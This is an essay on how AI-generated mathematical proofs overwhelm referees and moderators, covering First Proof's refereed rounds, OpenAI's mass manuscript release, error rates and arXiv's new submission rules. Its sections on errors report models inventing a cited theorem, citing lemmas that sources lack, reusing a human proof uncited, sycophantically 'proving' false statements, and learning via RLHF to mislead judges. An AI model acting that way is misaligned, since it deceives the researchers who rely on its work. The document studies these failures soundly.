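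On a public forum, an error needs to be found only once. After the comment about the 1977 paper, nobody else had to look into Barreto's claim. If the same proof goes to twenty professors by email, each has to check it from the beginning, without knowing whether a colleague has already found the mistake. Nobody counts these emails, and professors don't have to open them. A professor who ignores them all loses no time but may miss a correct proof. Jean d'Alembert had some months between the monk's memoirs, but a professor who replies to one of these emails may get a revised version the same evening, since a model can rewrite forty pages faster than a person can read them.

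### What the First Proof organisers received

In February 2026 a team of eleven mathematicians set a public challenge called First Proof. They posted ten lemmas, small results used as steps towards larger theorems, from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them with AI. OpenAI and Google sent attempts at all ten, and amateurs and professionals built systems in which several models criticized one another's work. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, estimated that the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten between them. But he told Scientific American that they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage" (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*).

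The organisers were unusually well placed to judge these pages, because they had chosen the problems from their own specialities and already had proofs of their own. Even so, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, a member of the team, said the round had taught them how difficult it can be to check whether an answer is correct. OpenAI also warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. An editor who receives a claim about an unsolved problem has no correct proof to compare it with.

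For the next round, the team decided to hire anonymous reviewers, paying them with grants and donations from AI companies. The team also limited what the reviewers would have to read, and it tested and graded four systems. Few others who screen proofs can do the same. A journal can stop accepting submissions for a while, but it rarely has money to pay referees.

### OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts

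On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in a public online folder, all produced by a model it had not released. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI presented the release as an attempt to do things properly. It had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and set out procedures for revising and citing the papers. It supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs and said more would follow. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning on ten problems and promised to pay for workshops and conferences to study the major results.

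The manuscripts took little effort to produce. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, and most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the company left more than nine-tenths of them out of the release. This spared mathematicians much work, but not all of the remaining papers had been through the same checks. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the papers for theoretical computer scientists, quotes OpenAI's notice that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

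On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of one sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Three is a small share of 722, and OpenAI withdrew them promptly, as one would hope, but the case shows how errors can spread when a model writes many papers that build on one another. A reader could have followed all the reasoning in either dependent paper and still been misled by the faulty construction.

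Reading the whole release would take many specialists. The selection for computer scientists alone lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science and 50 in combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. One combinatorics manuscript claims that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Any student can understand that statement, but few people can judge a proof of it, and many of them would also be the natural readers for other papers in the release.

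Critics had other objections besides the volume. The advisory group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined, saying such tests help it build better tools for science. More than two dozen Fields Medalists had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. According to TechSpot, some mathematicians also doubt whether they can build on the results without access to the model that produced them.

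This last objection is more convincing about understanding than about correctness. Mathematicians can check a complete proof without the model, just as they can check one whose author has died. But they learn a lot from asking an author what else they tried and why it failed, and ten summaries do little to replace that for 372 problems. There is also a question of fairness, because the company chose when to publish and received the publicity, while most of the people who had to read the papers were not on its payroll.

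OpenAI had shown in August that a smaller release can be easier on its readers. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results. People prepared a manuscript for each with the model's help, and the model then formalized each result in Lean, so readers could concentrate on what the results meant. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of computing at the company's ordinary prices.

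### True results that nobody has digested

Gatekeepers have two kinds of work, which are easy to confuse because both arrive as unread papers. A pseudo-proof takes up time only until someone finds the error, but a correct proof keeps taking up time after someone has checked it, because others still have to learn what it says and whether it matters. Sigurðsson expects AI to produce "a lot of papers that are correct but that nobody cares about", and better checking won't help with those.

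Tao's chain of steps from finding a proof to putting it in a textbook helps show where such papers get stuck. Finding a proof used to be the slowest step, but for many problems the main limit is now the cost of computing. A DeepMind team reported solving nine open Erdős problems in May at a few hundred dollars per problem.

Experts in the subject must next spend time verifying the proof, unless a proof assistant can do it. Even a formally verified proof then needs an explanation. Van Doorn takes proofs from a model, works out why they succeed, and rewrites them to be simpler, more general and easier to read. This work requires both ability and patience, and it earns less credit than solving the problem.

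Getting colleagues to absorb a result takes even more people. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, nine leading mathematicians contributed to a companion paper that confirmed the proof, discussed its importance and gave a streamlined version. The effort soon proved useful. People improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures. Giving each of the 372 problems in the October release the same treatment would take 3,348 contributions, nine for each problem. Most results will get far less attention, and many probably don't deserve this much.

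The last step, inclusion in a textbook, is the slowest. A textbook has room for only a few theorems, and its author usually waits to see which ones other people use. If hundreds of results arrive together and few are read, this will take longer, and a useful idea may go unnoticed among routine ones.

Litt is more cheerful about such an abundance of proofs. In an essay that circulated widely among mathematicians, Litt imagined a library containing every possible proof and argued that mathematicians who found it would be delighted and start reading at once, since their job is to understand things. That seems right for a library of correct proofs, where a book can go unread for a century without harm. It is less comforting for an editor, who also receives false proofs and whose authors want an answer this year.

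### Minutes to write and days to check

Checking a machine-written proof can now take far longer than producing it. As a rough illustration, suppose a person spends 10 minutes prompting a model for a 20-page attempt on an open problem, and a specialist needs two eight-hour days to check it. Checking then takes 96 times as long as prompting. If the person does this for one eight-hour day, the resulting 48 papers would take a specialist 96 working days to check, or nearly five months.

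Two days is an assumption, and the real time varies a lot. Craven thinks it would be possible to generate two papers a day on minor problems in a familiar area and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. At half a day per paper, the ratio falls to 24. But Craven would be choosing the problems, and a stranger's claim about a famous conjecture could easily take weeks to check.

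The backlog grows when papers arrive faster than specialists can check them. Suppose a field has 50 specialists who each spend two days a month checking, and each paper takes two days. Together they can keep up with 50 papers a month. If submissions double to 100 and the number of specialists stays the same, 50 papers are left over every month. After a year the backlog is 600 papers, and a new arrival has to wait another year for its turn. In general, if A papers arrive each month and the checkers finish C, the backlog after t months is (A − C) × t.

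Submissions usually grow gradually. If checkers can handle 50 papers a month, and submissions start at that rate and double every two years, as arXiv's total recently did, the backlog after two years is about 530 papers, or nearly 11 months of work. After four years it is about 2,800 papers, and the wait is more than four and a half years. The backlog grows fivefold in the second two years because the monthly surplus keeps growing. Doubling the number of checkers would help only for a time, and training a specialist takes years.

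In practice, checkers save a lot of time by stopping at the first serious error, as Edmund Landau's students did. Suppose that 80 of the 100 monthly papers contain an error that a specialist finds in two hours, and the other 20 need the full two days. The 80 papers take 20 days in total and the rest take 40, which leaves the specialists 40 days to spare.

Now suppose the models improve, and only 40 of the 100 papers contain an obvious error. Checking those takes 10 days, but checking the other 60 takes 120, so the specialists fall another 30 days behind every month. Some of the 60 will be correct and others will have a mistake on page 18, and a specialist has to read that far to tell which. Better models can therefore create more work for the checkers, at least while people do most of the checking.

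## How often machine-written solutions are wrong, and where the errors lie

Nobody knows how many of the 100 papers in that example would contain an error. Finding out would mean paying specialists to referee a random sample of the claims that reach journals and inboxes. Researchers have instead run AI systems on chosen sets of problems and graded the results. The error rates in these studies range from almost zero to 100 per cent, so a gatekeeper who wants a starting estimate has to find the study most like the paper that has just arrived.

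### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia is built around the company's Gemini Deep Think model and includes a verifier that reads each answer in ordinary prose and discards those it finds faulty. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how many were left at each stage.

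| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the problem Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that seem to be new | 5 |

People graded the answers in two steps. A larger group of mathematicians, most of them outside their own specialities, threw out wrong answers quickly and accepted that some of their judgements would be rough. Specialists then examined the 27 remaining candidates and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

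Of the 200 gradable answers, 137 (68.5 per cent) had a fundamental flaw, although all of them had passed an automatic check. Another 50 were valid arguments based on a misreading of the problem. The other 13 settled the intended question. Five of these pointed to a published solution, including the one for Problem 333 that Kevin Barreto overlooked. In three more cases, Aletheia found its own proof and people later discovered an older one. Three of the remaining five answers dealt with only one part of a problem, and the specialists thought that none of the five would make a research paper on its own.

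Five of the 200 answers, or one in 40, were new solutions. Establishing this took a lot of work, and the slowest step was searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant. The search reduced the count of new solutions from nine to five.

These figures are a fair guide to what happens when somebody runs a system over a whole list of problems and submits everything its own checker accepts. They are less useful for judging today's submissions in general, because the models have improved greatly in a year and the problems weren't typical. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia settled had stayed open because few people had looked at them, and that the right expert could have settled any of them easily.

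### First Proof's refereed rounds

Nobody formally graded the answers to First Proof's first challenge. Daniel Litt estimated that eight problems had been solved, while the Harvard Mathematics Department reported at least six. For the next round, the organisers ran every test themselves and recruited 30 specialists as referees.

For *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. The organisers first tried the problems on several leading models with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of the models solved any. Four systems then had one attempt at each problem, with up to 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by itself, and the others were harnesses from university teams.

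The referees met at Harvard in June, where two or three specialists read each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was correct and comprehensible, even if it was badly written or referenced. A solution with a gap could also pass, but only if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could repair it and that the repair would not need checking.

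One run failed for technical reasons, leaving 39 solutions. The referees passed 17, asked for major revisions to three and judged the other 19 to be worse than that, so 56 per cent did not pass. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems, but anyone checking the solutions has to read the failures as well.

At least four of the 22 failed solutions were openly presented as incomplete, so they were not pseudo-proofs. People seldom submit such solutions to journals. Without those four, 18 of 35 solutions failed, or about half.

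Pass rates varied widely between systems. ProofCouncil, a harness from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, produced passing solutions to six of the nine problems it answered. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each produced passing solutions to five of ten. Momus, from Princeton, produced only one, but timeouts had corrupted parts of its run.

The third round took place in October 2026 with five systems and ten new problems, whose known proofs ran to at most 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists all the scores. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, a harness called MerLean four and Anthropic's Siege three. Humanize, which runs on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, solved none. The organisers had introduced penalties for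 wrong answers, and Siege left five problems blank. Two of the five answers it gave were wrong. The referees received 45 solutions in total, of which 23 were correct, again about half.

First Proof (2026) also reported that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten cost $36 in total, so anyone with a modest budget can now send out proofs of this quality.

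First Proof is probably the best available model for what happens when someone asks a leading system to prove a lemma or minor conjecture and submits whatever it produces. It is too favourable a model for most open problems. Every First Proof problem had a short proof that its author had already written, whereas an open problem may have no short proof, or its statement may be false.

### Random conjectures and chosen results

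In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers on arXiv, at most one per paper, to avoid hand-picking problems. They gave each conjecture to a GPT model with a simple prompt. If the model could not settle it, they gave the conjecture and the failed attempt to a stronger model, and then, if needed, to a third. The three passes produced 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, and left 75 conjectures unresolved.

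A fresh copy of the model that wrote each answer then reviewed it, and 84 per cent of the 125 answers passed. More than 16 per cent may be wrong, because the reviewing copy may miss the same errors as the original and no specialist checked the results. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the 84 per cent as a rate of newly solved problems.

The study is more useful as a measure of how many claimed answers models can produce. A model can now produce one for more than 60 per cent of the conjectures in new papers, typically for one to three dollars each. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures are the obvious people to send the answers to.

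Results that a company has selected before release, such as OpenAI's October collection, are at the other extreme. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that by 10 October, four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others, which together make up 2.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts. The final figure can only be higher, since hardly anyone could have read much of the collection in four days. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 per cent of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI claimed a full solution for only 63 per cent of the 372 problems, and a solution of special cases for another 27 per cent.

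OpenAI's ten results from August, which had gone through more preparation, did better. A human audit found no substantive error remaining in any principal result. The audit is strong evidence about those ten papers, but it gives an expert very little help in judging a proof emailed by a stranger.

### Why the rates differ so much

Selection and difficulty probably account for most of the spread in error rates, and the two interact strongly. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems, solves 90 of them (roughly the proportion for which OpenAI released results in October), and writes a wrong proof for each of the rest. Its owner then releases only the proofs that pass a check, which passes 90 per cent of the correct proofs and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. The owner releases 81 correct proofs and 91 wrong ones, so 53 per cent are wrong. If the check passed only 1 per cent of the wrong proofs,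 the owner would release about nine of them, and the error rate would fall to 10 per cent.

If the problems are harder and the model solves only ten of the 1,000, the original check keeps nine correct proofs and lets through 99 wrong ones, so 92 per cent of the released proofs are wrong. The model and the check are no worse than before, but correct proofs are now so rare that even the small proportion of wrong ones that pass the check outnumbers them.

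This is why a low error rate on minor problems does not imply a low one on famous problems. Success rates also vary between sets of problems. Leech and colleagues contrast October's results on 372 of about 4,000 problems with the 45 per cent rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

The harness can matter as much as the model. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra among their models. Astra solved seven problems by itself, so one harness seems to have added two solutions and the other to have lost three. In the June round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed to solve a problem about random heat flow in an attempt that cost $11. ProofCouncil, which relied mainly on the same model, spent $313 and produced a proof that all three referees rated essentially flawless. An author who names only the model therefore leaves out important information.

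All these scores come from small samples. If the ten problems in a round were drawn at random from a larger collection, a score of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Luck could easily explain the gap between Astra's seven and ProofCouncil's nine, but not the gap between ProofCouncil's nine and Humanize's zero.

Unreported failures also make machine-written solutions look more reliable than they are. Feng and colleagues gave their full counts on Terence Tao's advice, and point out that people who argue that AI speeds up science usually present only the successes. Such accounts omit the hours spent checking wrong answers and searching for earlier proofs. An expert who receives one proof from a stranger may not know how many conjectures the sender asked about.

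Generating a hundred answers and sending the best one helps only if the sender can tell good answers from bad. Choosing the answer that looks most substantial probably won't work. In the study of random conjectures, even the unresolved attempts contained a median of five to eight proved statements, depending on the pass, and Jenne and colleagues found that they read as if a solution were close. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements it proved predicted whether the next model would succeed.

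Even odds therefore seem a reasonable starting estimate for a claim about a minor problem when the author used a leading model and cannot check the result. This is probably generous, given how First Proof chose its problems. A record of the run that shows a strong harness should raise the estimate, while the use of an open-weight model should lower it a lot, at least until such models improve. The odds that a paper contains a new answer to the intended problem must be lower still, since only five of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers were both new and addressed the intended problem.

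No study gives an error rate for claimed proofs of famous conjectures. Correct ones are so rare that gatekeepers should expect well over nine in ten claims to be wrong, even after the claimant has run some kind of check. They can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before spending two weeks on a paper, but the Jacobian counterexample showed that these odds don't justify rejecting one unread.

### Detail in the wrong places

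In their reports on First Proof's second round, specialist referees explained what was wrong with each solution. They repeatedly found that the systems worked out the routine parts carefully but passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes writing only that it followed from "standard arguments".

One of ChatGPT's solutions, to a problem about matroids (structures that generalize the idea of independence among vectors), was mostly clear and readable. It covered easy material at length, but the crucial step was a single vague paragraph that relied on standard arguments that were not enough and cited several important works unrelated to the claim. Another system's solution, to a different problem, also included an unnecessary explanation of an easy step, that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1.

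This adds to Tao's observation that polished text removes the traces of an author's struggle. Human authors usually write most where they had most difficulty, so a reader can use the length of a passage as a rough guide to where errors are likely. In these solutions the errors tend to be in the shorter passages, so a referee who checks the longest and densest pages first will find them sound and may start to trust the rest.

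The error in a machine-written solution can look small, as it does in ChatGPT's failed solution to the heat-flow problem. The problem concerns an equation for the temperature along a rod that receives random kicks everywhere, plus an extra push whenever the temperature passes through zero. The question was whether the equation could have more than one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over temperature profiles that stays the same over time.

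The solution correctly constructed one invariant measure, which is the easy half. To show that there was no other, it needed absolute continuity to hold from every starting profile. But the theorem it cited guarantees this only from *almost* every starting profile, meaning all except a set to which the known measure assigns probability zero.

Exceptions of probability zero, though often harmless, invalidate this proof because a second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on the exceptional profiles, which the theorem does not cover. The solution's stated "key point" was the stronger property, which rested on a misquotation of the theorem. The editors wrote in their summary that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. All three referees recommended rejection.

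### Citations that do not contain the result

A wrong citation can also hide the entire problem. Larry Guth of MIT contributed a question about maps between four-dimensional boxes. Suppose a map covers a target box once, in a suitable sense, without increasing the area of any surface, and the shortest side of the starting box is much shorter than that of the target. The task was to prove that the product of the starting box's two longest sides, its volume, or both must then exceed a certain quantity calculated from the sides of the target.

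ChatGPT's solution stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially the same as the problem. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper is real and on a related subject, but it contains no such theorem, as all three referees noticed.

Every step after the invented theorem was valid, so a reader who checked only the logic would have found nothing wrong. The cited paper was real, so a reader had to open it and look for the proposition to find the error. The people most likely to do so were specialists who already doubted that the result was known.

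ChatGPT's solution to an open problem in probability relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the works it cited for them. The referees observed that a slightly weaker form of one lemma would imply a version of Csóka's conjecture, which is also open, so the solution had in effect treated an open question as known.

Referees flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the 39 solutions. The October round was better, but reviewers still judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, according to First Proof. These figures cover both failures to give credit and citations that don't support a claim, so they don't show how many arguments were unsound.

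### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Some machine-written solutions contain no false step but still fail to settle the problem. One of the solutions to Guth's question proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. Another system was asked whether certain algebras have a property called proper proximality, and it used a definition of the property that it had made up.

Most of the 50 valid but meaningless answers in the Erdős run had a more innocent explanation. Aletheia had not been given the conventions on Bloom's website, and some technical terms have more than one accepted meaning. For example, "convolution" can refer to different ways of combining two sequences. The nth term of an additive convolution uses pairs of positions that add up to n, while the nth term of a Dirichlet convolution uses pairs that multiply to n, so a proof about one usually does not apply to the other.

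In other cases the error was in the source. Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial version of Problem 75 as the website stated it. The website had copied the statement accurately from a paper by Erdős, but outside experts then realized that Erdős had misstated the problem.

Jenne and colleagues met the same difficulty with counterexamples. Models used the trivial group, which has a single element, to refute one conjecture about numbers, and a one-point graph to refute another. In one response, the model called its example a "literal counterexample". Several responses also listed amendments that would rescue the conjecture, and many authors had probably taken those amendments for granted. The models gave these answers even though the prompt had asked them to read each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended.

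Such an answer can still be useful, because a badly stated conjecture's author will want to correct it. It becomes a pseudo-proof when the covering letter says that the conjecture is false. The difference often depends on a sentence in the introduction of another paper, and a proof assistant won't detect it, because the argument does prove the statement as written.

### Old results presented as new

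A solution can also be correct and answer the right question but contain nothing new. Aletheia's counterexample for Erdős Problem 397 turned out to answer a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled Problem 1089, although its authors seem not to have realized that Erdős had asked about it.

Feng and colleagues call one cause "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces material from its training data without citing the source. They searched Aletheia's reasoning record and found no sign that it had looked up the older proofs it appeared to rediscover, but they could not rule out that it had learned them in training. A gatekeeper who sees only the finished paper cannot even search the reasoning record.

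First Proof's referees found a more blatant example. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved a long-standing conjecture about how short a paper Möbius band can be, and he contributed a variant of the problem to First Proof. Three systems solved it by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two did not cite his paper. Both reused its labels B, T, D and H, and one followed parts of it line by line. The third system cited the paper, but only as background for a different part of the argument. The referees thought a human author who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

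All three solutions passed because the grading prioritized correctness. A journal would have treated them differently, so First Proof's pass rates do not measure the share of machine-written papers that are fit to publish.

### Why the errors are so convincing

Some of the best evidence for Tao's explanation, that developers optimize models for answers that look satisfactory, comes from outside mathematics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with a standard method in which people judge answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The models answered questions about long texts and completed programming exercises, and the judges had only a few minutes for each answer.

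The training made the models better at persuading the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer on the reading questions, and about 18 points more likely on the programming tasks. Proofs of open problems are harder to judge than either, so the same kind of training could plausibly have a similar effect there. However, the experiment used older models and cannot show how much of the smoothness of today's proofs comes from such training.

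Sycophancy is another cause of errors. In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev measured it by asking models to prove false theorems. They took difficult competition problems from 2025, used a language model to turn them into plausible but false statements, and had an expert refine the results. A simple request of this kind would be to prove that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. The formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

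When asked to prove false statements, GPT-5, the best of the models tested, gave a sycophantic answer 29 per cent of the time, "proving" the statement instead of saying that it was false. Changes to the prompt and extra training reduced the problem but did not remove it. The models tested are now more than a year old.

Sycophancy increased with problem difficulty, and this finding matters more for open problems. A model that can solve the original problem may detect that the altered version contradicts the solution. If the problem is beyond its ability, as an open problem is likely to be, the model has no solution with which to test the user's claim that the statement is true.

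More recent results suggest that the prompt makes a large difference. Jenne and colleagues told the models not to assume that a conjecture was true, and that an honest "unresolved" was far better than a proof with a gap. The models then offered more counterexamples than proofs and left more than a third of the conjectures unresolved. This shows that the newer models will often disagree or give up when the prompt allows it, although this test, unlike BrokenMath, did not ask for proofs of statements known to be false.

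In First Proof's June round, by contrast, OpenAI's prompt told ChatGPT not to return until it had a complete proof, and to prove or carefully cite every intermediate statement. The invented theorem in the solution to Guth's problem looks like a way of meeting both demands. ProofCouncil, which used mainly the same model, made some real progress on that problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. With only one run of each system, we can't be sure that the prompt explains the difference, but many amateurs probably make similar demands when they ask for a proof of a famous conjecture.

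A model's approval of a proof it has just written is very weak evidence that the proof is correct. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of their harness in which the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them, and the agents rejected only three of 831 submissions. A separate verifier, running on the same model, rechecked 206 of the accepted arguments and rejected 20. The researchers had not chosen those 206 at random, and the verifier may have been wrong about some of them.

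## Setting the rules for submission

There are too few specialists to read every machine-written proof, so preprint servers and forums have adopted rules that someone can apply without following the argument. For example, some rules limit how many papers a person may submit, and others punish authors who plainly have not read their own text. Because these rules don't depend on the mathematics, they are easy to apply but cannot separate a true theorem from a false one. Each also excludes some people it shouldn't.

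### Peer review before posting

arXiv has introduced four such rules since the autumn of 2025. The first covers surveys and position papers (articles that argue for an opinion) in computer science. arXiv now posts these only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. A language model can write a passable survey in minutes, and a moderator has to know the field to judge it, whereas anyone can check that a journal has accepted a paper.

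Much of the checking has moved to the journals, whose referees were already short of time, and a good survey now has to wait for them. In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To* (2026), Prachee Avasthi, an advocate of open science, recalls warning at the time that even the movement's strongest supporters were accidentally turning their servers into journals.

A claimed proof is a research paper, so this rule does not affect it. Extending the rule to famous conjectures would spare moderators some work, but early circulation can expose errors quickly. Many experts could read Vinay Deolalikar's argument about P and NP at once, so they found within a week that it failed. A journal would probably have sent it to one or two experts. arXiv does require some individual authors to post only work that a conventional journal has published.

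### A personal endorsement

On 21 January 2026 arXiv tightened its endorsement system. Newcomers used to qualify with just an institutional email address. Now anyone with no earlier papers on arXiv has to find a person to endorse them. The change ruled out the method that a chatbot had suggested to Paul Ginsparg's son.

Most of the extra work falls on the endorsers, who have to deal with requests from strangers. They only need to decide whether a paper belongs in a subject area such as number theory, and a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs there. A conscientious endorser can therefore let a false proof through without breaking any rule. The change is hardest on amateurs and on students at colleges where nobody does research.

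The endorsement requirement does not seem to have slowed submissions, since the number of mathematics papers on arXiv rose by more than half between January and August. Either newcomers with university addresses were never a large part of the growth, or they soon found endorsers.

### A year's suspension for unchecked text

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich announced on X that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked what a language model wrote. The examples that 404 Media quoted from the announcement include references to works that do not exist and remarks from the model to its user, such as an offer to change a summary and an instruction to fill in a table with the real numbers from the experiments. After the year, Dietterich wrote, the authors could post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had already accepted.

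Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave a somewhat milder account two months later in CERN Courier's *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and arXiv asks for peer-reviewed work only for some offences. Three peer-reviewed papers usually end the restriction.

The high standard of proof protects people who use a model to tidy their English, because arXiv cannot suspend them for a suspiciously smooth style. Staff can also apply the standard without knowing any mathematics, since looking up a reference takes a minute or two. Authors can appeal, as Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin mentioned when she welcomed the rule in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). She expects the rule to affect mainly paper mills, businesses that sell places on the author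 lists of ready-made papers. Other scholars thought a year's suspension too harsh for a first offence.

Co-authors are the most likely to be punished unfairly. arXiv normally holds everyone on a paper responsible, so one person's carelessness can get colleagues banned for a year even if they never saw the bibliography. It exempts people who were listed without their consent. When the paper comes from a physics collaboration with thousands of members, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration. Sigurðsson knows of several cases in which a member posted a manuscript without clearance or an outsider put a collaboration's name on one.

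Enforcing the rules takes a lot of work, because even when a detection program or a reader flags a paper, a person has to rule on the case and answer any appeal. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that this could become onerous. A study co-written by Ginsparg had found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted on four preprint servers in 2025, and estimated that thousands of manuscripts with such references would appear on arXiv every year. If arXiv acted on one in fifty of these manuscripts, the risk of suspension would not be much of a deterrent. Sigurðsson adds that detection tools soon go out of date, because the models improve and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

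The threat of suspension did not stop the growth in submissions, which passed 30,000 a month for the first time in March and 40,000 in September. The threat may have persuaded some authors to check their bibliographies.

The rule does very little about false proofs. Anyone can delete a chatbot's stray remark, and a program can check that every reference exists. Showing that a lemma is false may take a specialist days, and the author can dispute the finding. Even an undisputed error is not evidence of carelessness, since Andrew Wiles made one too. ChatGPT's solution to Larry Guth's problem credited an invented theorem to a real paper, so a program that looks up titles would have passed it. A specialist could have reported the invention, but only after doing the kind of reading the rule is supposed to spare specialists.

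### Two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter in every subject to two new papers per calendar month. An older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies, and has been in force since 2024 according to Wen Le (2026) of the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Rejected papers count towards the monthly limit because they have already taken up a moderator's time. A paper that the author withdraws before arXiv announces it does not count.

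Boboris called the cap a stopgap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few authors who were well above it. Nobody is sure what a reasonable limit is now, and arXiv wants time to work this out and to improve its moderation tools.

The cap takes almost no effort to enforce, because software can count submissions. But it is easy to get around, because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) therefore expected large collaborations to take turns submitting. arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill can do the same.

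Submissions still reached a record in October, the cap's first month. Times Higher Education reported a total of 42,152, which was 4.4 per cent higher than September's. The average monthly increase over the previous two years had been just under 3 per cent. At two papers each, October's total required at least 21,076 submitters, so a few people with very fast models cannot account for it.

The record does not prove that the cap failed. Submissions might have risen further without it. The cap was also meant to stop a small group of authors from taking up so much of the moderators' time, and the monthly total does not measure that.

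The cap limits mass submission of false proofs to arXiv. Somebody who generates 48 papers in a day can now post only two of them that month, though they can still send the other 46 to journals and professors. The cap doesn't stop a person who believes they have proved a famous conjecture, because they need to submit only one paper. If readers find a gap in the proof, the author can post a corrected version without using the second submission. arXiv limits replacements only after the fifth version, and then to one a week.

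Avasthi mainly objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science that can enter the public record to its volunteers' free hours. Researchers who use AI and automated laboratories can get from one question to the next in days, and the fastest of them will reach the limit first. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once after two years of work will reach it too, as will a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. Yet arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while the others roughly doubled. Avasthi would direct any limits at the few authors whom Dietterich blames for much of the strain, speed up papers linked to raw data, code and a record of what AI tools did, and use machines to help screen submissions.

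Avasthi is right that the cap restricts many people who have done nothing wrong. But to restrict only the offenders, someone would have to identify them and handle their appeals, the same expense that worried Richardson about suspensions. The proposed remedy also suits laboratory science better than pure mathematics. A proof usually has no raw data behind it. A log of the model's work shows how the text was produced, but not whether one step follows from another, and a false proof can have as full a log as a true one. The closest equivalent to such records in mathematics is a formal proof.

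### Disclosure and responsibility

arXiv requires authors to report any significant use of text-generating AI and tells them not to list a model as an author. Everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they came about. A working group of mathematicians and other scholars made similar demands on 2 June 2026 in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. The group wants every paper to have a section that lists the software and computing resources behind it, and notes that many journals and publishers already have guidelines on this.

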